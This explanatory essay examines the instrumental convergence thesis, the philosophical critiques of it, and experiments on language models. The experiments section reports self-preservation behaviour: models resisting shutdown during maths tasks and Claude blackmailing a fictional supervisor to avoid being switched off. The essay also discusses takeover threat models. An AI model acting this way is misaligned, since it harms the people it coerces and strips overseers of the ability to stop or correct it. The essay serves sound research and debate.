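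Suppose a robot can play chess, play checkers or let itself be switched off. If we treat each option as a single world and draw each world's utility independently from the same bell curve, shutdown is best a third of the time. If we then describe shutdown in more detail, with the operator equally likely to scrap, store, sell or study the hardware, the robot's situation hasn't changed. But shutdown now has the average utility of four worlds, so the probability that it is best falls to about 28%. Describing chess and checkers in the same detail brings the probability back to a third. The theorems about reward functions leave open a similar choice of description, which Thorstad's Dreamland example relies on.

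If Gallow insisted on the most detailed worlds that Sia can tell apart, the result would depend on how many such worlds each act might lead to, which nobody could count for a real system. Tarsney's results also depend on how one divides outcomes, and he remarks that absolute power may be impossible if the division is fine enough.

The symmetry assumption also makes some kinds of goals far more likely than others. Suppose a machine can make from 0 to 9 paperclips. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank these ten outcomes from worst to best, and in only one of them is every extra paperclip an improvement. If all rankings are equally likely, we should be almost certain that the machine doesn't always prefer more paperclips to fewer. That is a strong conclusion about an agent we claim to know nothing about, and it practically excludes the kind of goal Omohundro had in mind. Giving simple goals more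 weight would probably strengthen the case for acquiring resources, since more material helps with making as many of something as possible. But whether AI systems tend to have simple goals depends on how people build and train them.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't help here, because it concerns only what is possible. Gallow accepts random sampling only for the sake of argument. He thinks one could fairly object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves finding well-motivated probabilities to future research. He adds that the exact figure may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be worrying enough. But his theorems don't support that figure for a real system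 unless its goals are at least roughly symmetric and it faces a choice that the theorems can rank.

Tarsney's result about Interiority comes closest to avoiding the problem, because it holds for every agent that prefers some outcome to another, however likely each goal is. But the list of outcomes must still include everything the agent cares about. A robot that dislikes owning more processors than it needs might turn down extra ones even if they would help it bring about any outcome on the list.

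## Theorem, simplified model or prediction: how critics classify the thesis

Gallow and Tarsney proved results about agents with randomly drawn goals, but Omohundro was writing about machines that people will build. He classified his claim in three different ways between 2008 and 2016, and his critics have proposed several other classifications.

### "Will", "costs" and "should"

Omohundro writes the abstract of his 2008 paper as though he were reporting a result. He says the paper "shows" that intelligent systems need careful design and that the drives "will appear" in them. He softens this only slightly, saying that self-improvement will lead "almost all" systems to protect their utility functions. In the introduction, he attributes the chess robot's behaviour to the "intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

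In 2012 Omohundro called the drives economic, meaning, as in the Summit talk, that a system can override them but must give something up to do so. In his 2016 post, he described each drive as something a system with a given goal "should" do.

The shutdown calculation shows how far apart these claims are. In the basic case, the chess robot expects to play 50 games if it complies with its operator and 95 if it resists. One can then say three things:

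- Complying costs the robot 45 games.
- The robot should resist.
- The robot will resist.

The loss can be calculated from the robot's estimates. A claim about what the robot "should" do also assumes that an agent ought to do whatever best serves its goal. A claim about what it "will" do further assumes that this robot does what it ought to.

A dentist who tells her patients that they should floss if they want to keep their teeth is right even if none of them does. If she predicts that they *will* floss, she'll be wrong about many of them, because they forget, don't believe her, or care more about getting to bed. A machine might likewise fail to prevent its own shutdown because it doesn't know what the off switch does, can't find a way around it, or has another goal that matters more. To get from "should" to "will", Omohundro relies on his claim that self-improving systems become rational,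 which Armstrong and his co-authors gave several reasons to doubt.

The 2012 wording also separates having a drive from acting on it. If the robot values obeying its operator as much as 60 games of chess, it will comply, even though it gives up 45 games by doing so. On the economic reading it has the drive, but nobody could tell from watching it.

Omohundro suggested another argument for moving from "should" to "will" in the same year. He imagined a rational designer choosing, from machines with limited computing power, the one whose actions best serve the *designer's* utility function. The machine itself needn't reason at all. Insects are expert at avoiding predators even though their actions are pre-programmed, and Omohundro counts this as self-protection. But such a system's behaviour depends on what shapes it. Evolution favours insects that survive, while an engineer who wants a working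 off switch will pick a machine that doesn't interfere with it. This argument therefore supports the drives only if they serve the designer, or if the machine starts redesigning itself to suit its own goal.

Omohundro sees no great difficulty in any of this. He writes in the 2016 post that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument about the off switch and explains it to his friends, while adults at his lectures have screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence. The nephew has understood the claim about what a system "should" do, but the claim about what it "will" do needs the support of a rigorous science of how goal-driven systems behave, which Omohundro calls for in the same post.

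### Could arise, or very likely would

In *AI prediction case study 5*, part of an assessment of famous predictions about AI, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh class Omohundro's thesis as a general statement about AI designs that rests on philosophical argument and expert judgement. They note that his expertise is in mathematics and machine learning, not philosophy. They also distinguish a weak thesis, that an AI system of a generic design *could* end up with the drives, from a strong thesis, that it *very likely would*.

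They consider the weak thesis nearly certain. Omohundro describes how a chess program could come to improve itself, maximise utility and gather resources. Each step makes the program better at chess, so each is consistent with its original programming.

The weak thesis alone is not very informative, since a great many things could arise in some AI system. But Armstrong and his co-authors add that only specially tailored or unusual goals would *safely* rule the drives out. This matters more to someone deciding on precautions because, if they are right, she usually can't be sure that a system lacks the drives.

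The strong thesis needs more, and they list four assumptions that Omohundro leaves unstated:

1. Superintelligent AI systems would have different motivations from a significant part of humanity, or else ordinary humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.
2. The advantages of being harder to exploit outweigh the disadvantages of becoming an expected-utility maximiser.
3. Realistic AI systems with utility functions are similar enough for general claims to hold for almost all of them.
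4. Realistic AI systems have the drives so strongly that they will sacrifice anything else to their goals.

Omohundro needs the assumption about similarity because any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, so two maximisers may have nothing else in common. He also needs the assumption about strength because a drive for more resources is harmless in a system that won't hurt anyone to get them.

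Armstrong and his co-authors think that both assumptions could hold if AI systems had fairly simple goals. In the early 2010s, they found it reasonable to expect such goals because human morality is probably hard to express as code and most of the goals people had proposed for AI were very simple. Developers of large language models train a network on huge amounts of human writing and on judgements of its answers, rather than writing out a goal as code. So the difficulty of coding morality is no longer much of a reason to expect simple goals, though it doesn't follow that the goals will be complicated or good.

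### Humans as counterexamples

The assumption about human motivation comes from a test of the thesis. Philosophers had argued that an AI system could have any motivation a human has. If that is true, and if the drives appear in almost any intelligent agent, they should appear in people.

People often don't fit Omohundro's thesis. They don't maximise expected utility, though financial traders at work come closest. Many make no effort to become more rational, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. Some people sacrifice their cognitive abilities for other pleasures, and many reject high-powered careers. Omohundro cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis. Armstrong and his co-authors reply that people who lack this desire are then evidence against the thesis, unless his idea of self-improvement is too narrow.

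One reader of the case study objected that giving up a means for the sake of an end is no counterexample. Spending money on a holiday in Tahiti doesn't show that the traveller never had a use for money. Similarly, a drinker who gives up some clarity of mind for pleasure is trading something useful for something he values in itself. This is a good defence of the claim that clarity of mind is useful, but a weaker defence of the prediction, because we could not have inferred from the usefulness of clarity that he would stay sober.

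Another reader pointed to limits that humans face but hardly any AI system would. Learning takes up years in which people could be earning, their lives are short, and their abilities fade. They also discount the future heavily, often by 10% a year or more. Suppose a course of study costs effort worth 1 now and brings a benefit worth 2 in ten years. A person who discounts at 5% a year values the benefit at 1.23 today and takes the course. A person who discounts at 10% values it at 0.77 and doesn't take it. But whether AI systems escape such limits depends on how people use them. For example, a program that ends after one task has far less time to benefit from self-improvement than a student does.

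In 2012, Omohundro's own explanation was that most people have much richer goals than the chess robot. They balance a narrow interest like chess against compassion and other broad concerns, and society punishes those who don't. He expected the drives in people, companies and political groups "guided by simplistic goals". This accounts for the human evidence, but it narrows the claim from systems of any design to systems with simple goals.

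Some critics think the argument shifts between two senses of "goal". In the everyday sense, people have goals but won't do just anything to achieve them. In decision theory, an agent's utility function already includes everything that could restrain the agent, and hardly any human would accept a written function as the only thing he cares about. So a defender can't use people as evidence that intelligent agents have goals in the everyday sense, then switch to the technical sense to infer that an AI system will do anything to achieve its goals. The defender has to show that AI systems will have goals in the technical sense and that nothing in those goals will restrain them.

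### Häggström's four challenges

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström also raises human motives as a challenge to the combination of instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. His other challenges are self-referential goals, an argument from physics, and moral realism.

Goals that refer to the agent itself can contradict the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. A superintelligent system whose final goal is to be less intelligent than a dog can't achieve that goal and remain superintelligent. Armstrong had already conceded in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some motivations are mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. This barely weakens the thesis, since most goals, including winning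 at chess, don't specify how intelligent the agent should be.

The physicist Max Tegmark has challenged the thesis, partly because he worries that a goal may stop making sense as a system learns more. A robot ordered to guard the centre of the universe, for example, has no clear way to continue once it learns that there isn't one. Tegmark also suggests that a machine might come to find the goal its makers gave it as banal as people find compulsive reproduction, which they avoid even though they understand that their genes favour it.

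The comparison with genes doesn't refute Omohundro's derivation of goal preservation, because spreading genes was never people's final goal, so they haven't abandoned one. As Tegmark himself says, people are loyal to their own jumble of emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. The comparison better shows that a process can shape an agent for one purpose and leave it with others, which is also why Turner stopped assuming that a trained network's goal is its reward. Goals that stop making sense are a harder problem for Omohundro. His robot resists changes that would lead to less chess, but this gives no guidance to a system whose goal no longer has a clear meaning.

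Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If a sufficiently intelligent system would discover these truths and act on them, it couldn't have just any goal. This challenge requires the system to act on the truths as well as discover them. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which allows for a system that learns murder is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it.

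The challenge from human motives is that people don't divide their aims neatly into ends and means. For example, someone might take up running for her health, come to love it, and keep running after her doctor tells her to stop. Häggström also discussed problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals in an interview, *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). If AI systems were like the runner, they might value survival or resources for their own sake, and the drives would be harder to remove because they would no longer depend on the original goal. They might also come to value obedience for its own sake. Their behaviour would therefore be harder to predict, but not safer.

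Häggström finds all four challenges "far from conclusive", but thinks they justify caution about predictions drawn from the theory. He thinks its scope is still unclear and its foundations need more rigour. He also considered the theory the only framework available for predicting what a superintelligent system would want.

### A simplified model

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reading Omohundro's thesis the way economists read supply and demand curves, as a description of how simplified agents behave. Such a model can be useful even if it isn't true of any real system. Designers could explain how and why a particular system would depart from the model, and judge whether the departure makes the system safer.

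The off-switch game is a good example of this use, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed Omohundro's simpler model for comparison. Omohundro's robot is certain of its goal, and they changed only that assumption. They could then say when the new robot would leave its off switch alone and how many mistakes its owner would have to make before it stopped doing so.

If the thesis is a simplified model, the question is how accurate it is and for which systems. Economists can compare their curves with sales figures, and they know of markets where the curves are misleading. In the early 2010s nobody had comparable data about advanced AI. It is also risky to treat the model as the default and expect others to explain their departures from it. The designers of an ordinary chess engine, which departs from the model in almost every respect, have no need to justify the difference.

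Armstrong and his co-authors cite the failure of past counterarguments as further evidence for Omohundro's thesis and for the related claim that AI systems would be dangerous unless programmed exceptionally well. Critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, some in question sessions at conferences, and each time the defenders found a flaw. If counterarguments usually turn out to be wrong, the next one probably is too, especially if it looks easy.

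This is sensible advice for anyone with a quick fix, but it is weak evidence for the strong thesis, because a failed proposal for making AI safe doesn't show that AI is likely to have the drives. The defenders also chose which proposals to answer and judged their own answers. Philosophers have since published criticisms that aren't quick fixes, in which they ask what the argument claims.

### Useful, pursued and pursued to catastrophe

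Thorstad, like Gallow, separates what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue, and he adds a claim about how far it will pursue it. His first claim, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. His second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. His third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

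Thorstad notes that several recent papers define instrumental convergence only in terms of usefulness, although arguments for catastrophe need much more. He gives hoping for his monthly salary as an example of mildly pursuing resources. Far fewer people seek great power at other people's expense, and very few want to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

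Omohundro's 2008 paper claims that more processors would help a chess robot, that the robot will try to get them, and that it will do so with no regard for anyone else's safety. The last claim follows from the stipulation that the robot cares only about chess. For other systems, the claim requires an assumption Armstrong lists, that they will sacrifice anything for their goals.

Thorstad considers a common argument for that assumption: people will soon deploy misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their makers didn't intend or wouldn't want, and such systems would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned but nothing to fear.

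The argument needs more than a slightly wrong goal. A system might care far too little about people losing control of their future, or it might care so much about another goal that the gains outweigh everything else. Suppose a chess robot counts the disempowerment of humanity as being as bad as losing a million games. That penalty deters it from seizing power if it could never gain more than a few thousand games by doing so, but not if it would gain two million. A goal without an upper limit is therefore a much greater worry than a slightly wrong one.

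There are real cases of systems learning the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for leaving few *visibly* dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys as well as open chests with them, and in places with many keys it ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such cases come from simple systems and fall far short of what the argument needs. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

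The answer is evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could act and the harmful step were one of hundreds that nobody had pointed out. Thorstad's general point still holds, which is that anyone who predicts catastrophic pursuit has to make some claim about how developers build and train the systems, because ignorance about the systems' goals can't support the prediction.

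### What it is to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that even Goal Realization, which looks like the safest of Thorstad's three claims, is unclear until we know what it means for an action to promote a goal. The usual answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to come about, but this leaves the baseline for comparison unspecified.

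Philosophers have tried several baselines for judging whether an action promotes a goal, and Sharadin finds a counterexample to each. One baseline is doing nothing. If Artie will get a job only if he does nothing, then doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, but it can't be better than itself. Comparing the action with not performing it also fails, because if Artie didn't perform it, he might do something else that works equally well.

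A third baseline is the probability of success just before the action. Suppose Artie wants tenure and will choose one of three ways of working:

| How Artie publishes | Chance that he chooses it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never | 2% | 0.1% |

Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so on this account doing so works against his goal. But he surely has some reason to publish sporadically, since he might otherwise publish nothing.

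Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only *rather than* some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if the alternative is publishing regularly. Reasons are comparative in the same way. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, but this puts his neighbours in danger only if he has no other options.

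Sharadin thinks almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to pursue extreme resources rather than none, but that this is harmless, because a system will rarely face that choice, and people could make sure of this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A reason to pursue extreme rather than *moderate* resources would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now needs a dollar, not a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do better to avoid the million.

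One might object that a million dollars would help a little even with the gum, for example by paying a passer-by for a stick if the shop is shut. Sharadin's best answer is that having resources is not the same as pursuing them, as with Gallow's billion dollars. Extreme wealth is harder to get than moderate wealth, and trying to get it can fail in worse ways. Sharadin thinks this also applies to goals with no upper limit, such as calculating the digits of π. More computers would produce more digits, but an agent that tried to acquire all the world's computers might end up with none.

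He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is met. Owning more energy doesn't make the world more like one in which somebody has counted every grain of sand, so on this view it doesn't promote the count. But by the same reasoning, buying a ticket to Paris wouldn't promote the goal of being there. Because of cases like this, supporters usually combine the view with probability, and this again raises the question of what to compare.

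An agent that maximises expected utility already compares its options. The chess robot stopped at two extra processors because a third would have left it worse off. The deduction therefore still holds, despite Sharadin's argument, for an agent with a known goal and known options. His argument does weaken the step from "useful" to "useful for almost any goal", because whether something is useful now depends on the agent's alternatives as well as its goal. He concludes that we needn't be scared, at least by arguments of this kind. He grants that some goals would make a system very dangerous, and a developer might build one.

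### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

All these critics ask what the thesis assumes. The clause "unless explicitly counteracted" raises the separate problem of whether anything could show the thesis to be wrong.

Newton's law of inertia has the same form. A body keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line unless a force acts on it. The law is not true by definition, because physicists can identify forces separately from the change in motion, for instance by measuring friction. Omohundro's thesis also needs a separate way to tell whether someone has counteracted a drive. Otherwise, any AI system that lacks a drive could be counted as one in which the drive was counteracted, and the thesis would be true by definition.

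The word "explicitly" helps, since it suggests a deliberate measure against a particular drive. Some cases are still hard to classify:

| What the developers did | Did they explicitly counteract self-protection? |
|---|---|
| Penalised the system in training for tampering with its off switch | Yes |
| Made it unsure of its goal so that it would defer to its owner | Yes |
| Trained it to follow instructions in general | Unclear |
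| Trained it on human writing, in which people often defer to others | Probably not |
| Gave it a task that ends in ten minutes | No, but it has little to gain by staying on |

If general training to follow instructions counts as explicit counteraction, a supporter can argue that nearly every obedient assistant on the market is consistent with the thesis. If it doesn't, a critic can claim that each of them refutes it. A chess robot with a hand-written goal has an obvious version without safeguards to compare it with. A trained network may not, because the training that gives it something like a goal also affects how it responds to an off switch. Sharadin's question about the baseline applies here too. One workable answer is to compare systems that differ only in whether their training covered shutdown, and measure how often the system without such training resists.

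Supporters have a second excuse in the phrase "sufficiently advanced", because they can say that any compliant system wasn't advanced enough. A tester can deal with this by first checking whether the system can work out that shutdown would end its task and can find a way to prevent it. If it can't do both, its compliance is no evidence either way. Supporters have a third excuse if nobody lists the LessWrong Wiki's "pathological cases" and Omohundro's perverse goals in advance, because they can then say that any counterexample is one of these exceptions.

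The excuses also weaken the support that a positive result gives the thesis. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* treats the behaviour of o1, another OpenAI model, as explained by theory and long predicted by experts. Suppose the strong thesis gives an 80% chance that a system without safeguards will resist shutdown, and a rival view gives 20%. One system that resists multiplies the odds of the thesis against its rival by four, and one that complies divides them by four. But somebody who would have explained away compliance was never committed to the 80%, so resistance supports her version less.

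The versions of the thesis differ in what would count against them:

| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A system with this goal *should* resist shutdown | An error in the reasoning, or a false belief about what shutdown does to the goal |
| The drives *could* arise | Only a demonstration that they can't |
| The drives are *very likely* without safeguards | A low rate of drives in a fair sample of such systems |
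| The drives *will* appear in every advanced system without safeguards | One clear exception |
| The thesis is a *simplified model* | A rival model that predicts behaviour better |

Omohundro also predicts what happens when somebody tries to counteract a drive. In 2012 he imagined a designer who stops the chess robot from robbing people at cash machines by making it averse to coming within ten feet of one. The robot still has a use for money, so it robs people from ten feet away. If the designer teaches it not to take things by force, it hires someone else to do it. In the 2016 post he says simple proposals tend to bring back the same kinds of behaviour in a more complicated form. If he is right, a system should get round a narrow safeguard when it has another route to the same end. A system that stopped trying would count against the prediction, even though somebody had counteracted the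 drive.

The economic reading can also be tested, because it implies that a drive should respond to changes in the trade-offs. By the shutdown calculation, a system should resist less when resisting has greater drawbacks, when it expects a restart, or when it believes that a replacement will finish its task equally well. If it resists just as often whether or not these conditions hold, it probably isn't protecting its goal. It may value staying on as an end in itself, have misunderstood its instructions, or be copying behaviour from its training data. Such a system might still be dangerous, but for a different reason from the one Omohundro gives.

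## What experiments on AI systems show

Since 2025, researchers have tested several steps of Omohundro's argument on language models, which produce text and can operate a computer when connected to software tools. In some tests, models interfered with attempts to switch them off. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, but it supports his argument only if the models interfered because shutdown would have kept them from achieving a goal.

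A language model may resist shutdown for other reasons. Its training text includes stories about machines that fight to survive, and it may be imitating them. Later training rewards it for completing tasks, which may leave it with a habit of getting past obstacles, whether or not it works out what shutdown would mean for its goal. Its instructions may also be ambiguous. If a user asks for ten solved problems and also mentions a shutdown, the model may misjudge which matters more to the user.

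Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing one feature of a test and seeing whether the model still resists:

| Change to the test | Reasoning from a goal | Imitation of text | Trained habit | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has finished its task before the shutdown | Stops resisting | May still resist | May still resist | Stops resisting |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Stops resisting | May still resist | May still resist | May still resist |
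| The instructions clearly put shutdown first | Still resists, unless obedience matters more to it | May still resist | May still resist | Stops resisting |

A model may not believe what the testers tell it, and more than one explanation of its behavior may be true, so a single test rarely establishes why it behaved as it did.

### Coherent preferences

Omohundro's argument starts from the claim that advanced AI systems come to maximise expected utility. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could represent language models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these descriptions, presenting each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

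Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μ(*x*) and a variance of σ²(*x*), the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *z*. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

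This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes ran in a circle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, also came closer to the average utility of its possible results.

In another test, Mazeika and colleagues examined whether models value situations as means to an end. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. One starting situation might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. An agent that values the starting situations only for where they lead should prefer them in proportion to those chances, and the larger models came closer to doing so. This is some evidence that they value things instrumentally. But a model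 could also have learned the same rankings by imitating people's writing, which shows which situations they welcome because of what usually follows.

The results on Omohundro's individual drives were mixed. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which fits his claim about goal preservation, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. But larger models tended to dislike gaining power by coercion, and models' moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't grow with size.

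The method can't show that a model's preferences are complete in Thornley's sense. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" will choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album even if it has no preference between them. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. Detecting a preferential gap would require adding a dollar to the egg and seeing whether that settles the choice.

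Mazeika and colleagues' results also don't support Omohundro's explanation of why systems become coherent. He expected systems to find and repair their own vulnerabilities, but the models in this study had no chance to do that. The study found that larger models have more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models are trained on much of the same text. If so, the models may have picked up their coherence from human writing, along with many of their preferences.

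Later work disputes how coherent the preferences are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a stricter rule than the absence of circular preferences. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the rule requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without creating a circle. The paper found that models' inconsistencies were too large to be explained as noise around a single ranking, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

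But the rule can fail even when a single ranking exists. It holds if the noise is equally large for every outcome, but the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise differ. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, which rank them in that order, and A has a variance of 4 while B and C have almost none. The model will then choose B over C nearly every time but A over C only about 84% of the time. The stronger challenge to a single utility function is therefore the finding in the paper's title, that several rankings together predict the choices better than one. Such a model would resemble the company board in Bales's example, whose members each have a consistent ranking but whose collective votes can form a cycle.

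In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is little evidence of what the models themselves prefer, but it suggests that being good at many tasks hasn't made them consistent at valuing things.

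### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A model might rank outcomes with perfect coherence without the ranking affecting what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to its choices. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the earlier finding of orderly preferences held up well on this measure.

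They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. In 8,400 comparisons, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance.

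A null result like this could mean that the models were already performing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both. When they told the models how important it was to do well, the results beat those produced without that instruction 76.8% of the time. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the work. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work got worse, so the models did respond to some consequences. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a trained response is the most likely explanation for the decline.

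Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which acts on its utility function, these models apparently don't act on theirs, at least in how much effort they make. Their effort depends much more on the user's instructions. If anything functions as a goal in a language model, it is more likely to be the task in its instructions than its ranking of outcomes.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test on thirteen models, as Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They asked each model to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models in the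 test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

When the researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if that interfered with its task reduced its resistance to 67%. Resistance dropped to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

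Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. This explanation is close to Omohundro's own. But Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from the test. Nothing harmful depended on the outcome, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from one model.

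Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models had misunderstood what their users wanted. They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. When the prompt warned the model about the shutdown and told it to comply, it did so in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers clearly stated that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to let it happen, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied every time in tests of 500 runs. All three models also complied when the prompt added that a newer model would replace them.

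Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In the version with the warning, 89% of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the DeepMind team sent the message *after* a model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time.

Some researchers replied that this was still instrumental convergence. They argued that a model infers that shutdown would stop it from finishing the task, and resists unless its instructions say clearly enough that shutdown comes first. On this view, the clearer prompt worked because the models put following instructions ahead of finishing the maths, so its success didn't rule out that they had earlier resisted shutdown in order to finish the task. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, and others distinguish between protecting a task the user has just set and protecting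 oneself in general, and think the latter would be much more worrying. If instructions can set a model's goal, they can also set limits on it. The reply is that a model could resist shutdown without a lasting drive to survive, because it could infer for each new task that staying on would help.

That reply is right that Omohundro's argument doesn't require a survival instinct. His chess robot has none, so the lack of one in these models doesn't count against him. But the test doesn't clearly support him either. If Gemini interpreted the user's instructions as a request to get past the message, it was trying to follow them. Its compliance after finishing the maths fits both explanations, as the table above shows.

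A better test would keep the original, less clear prompt and tell the model that another system will finish the problems equally well. According to the shutdown calculation, the model should then resist less. The DeepMind team mentioned a replacement only with the clearer instructions, when the models were already complying every time, so resistance could not fall any further.

### Resistance without a task to protect

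In an experiment that Thorstad also describes, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to fictional company emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In another version, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that the replacement would have the same goals and do the job better. In the shutdown calculation, being off was then worth at least as much as staying on, so a model that cared only about the company's work had nothing to gain by resisting. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail.

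Some models wrote that they didn't trust the claim about the replacement. If they really doubted it, they could still have been protecting a goal. Others said that self-preservation was critical, or cited ethical rules that nobody had given them. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the behavior was due to a wish to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion about the set-up.

Imitation is a good explanation for at least part of this behavior. An executive with a secret, a deadline and a machine that has read his emails would make a familiar thriller plot, and a model trained on fiction has learned how such plots continue. Imitated behavior could still harm the executive if the emails were real, and if imitation is the cause, removing the conflict between the model's goal and the shutdown isn't enough to remove the danger.

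### Benchmarks of instrumental behaviour

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of 76 scenarios that researchers can run on many models. The scenarios cover avoiding shutdown, copying oneself, hacking, deception and similar behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, took up this question with OLMo-3, a family of open models whose developers also released copies saved during training. They could therefore run the same 76 scenarios at 16 points in the training of a single model. By the first of these points, the model had learned to copy example answers. It next learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for solving problems, such as maths and programming,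 that a program can check automatically. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour:

| Point in training | Share of responses showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of rewards for correct solutions | 46.1% |
| End of training | 11.8% |

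Between the first and last points, 13 scenarios stopped producing such responses and 3 started to. This fall was significant at the 0.05 level, though the paper's abstract and results give slightly different significance levels. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same responses, the two judges agreed on only 69% on average, and on 55% at the peak. The prompts are also far from neutral. One asks the model how it would deal with climate sceptics who might disrupt a conference, and invites it to include steps that people might not notice. A model that proposes something underhand may just be answering the question. It also only has to write about the behaviour, not carry it out.

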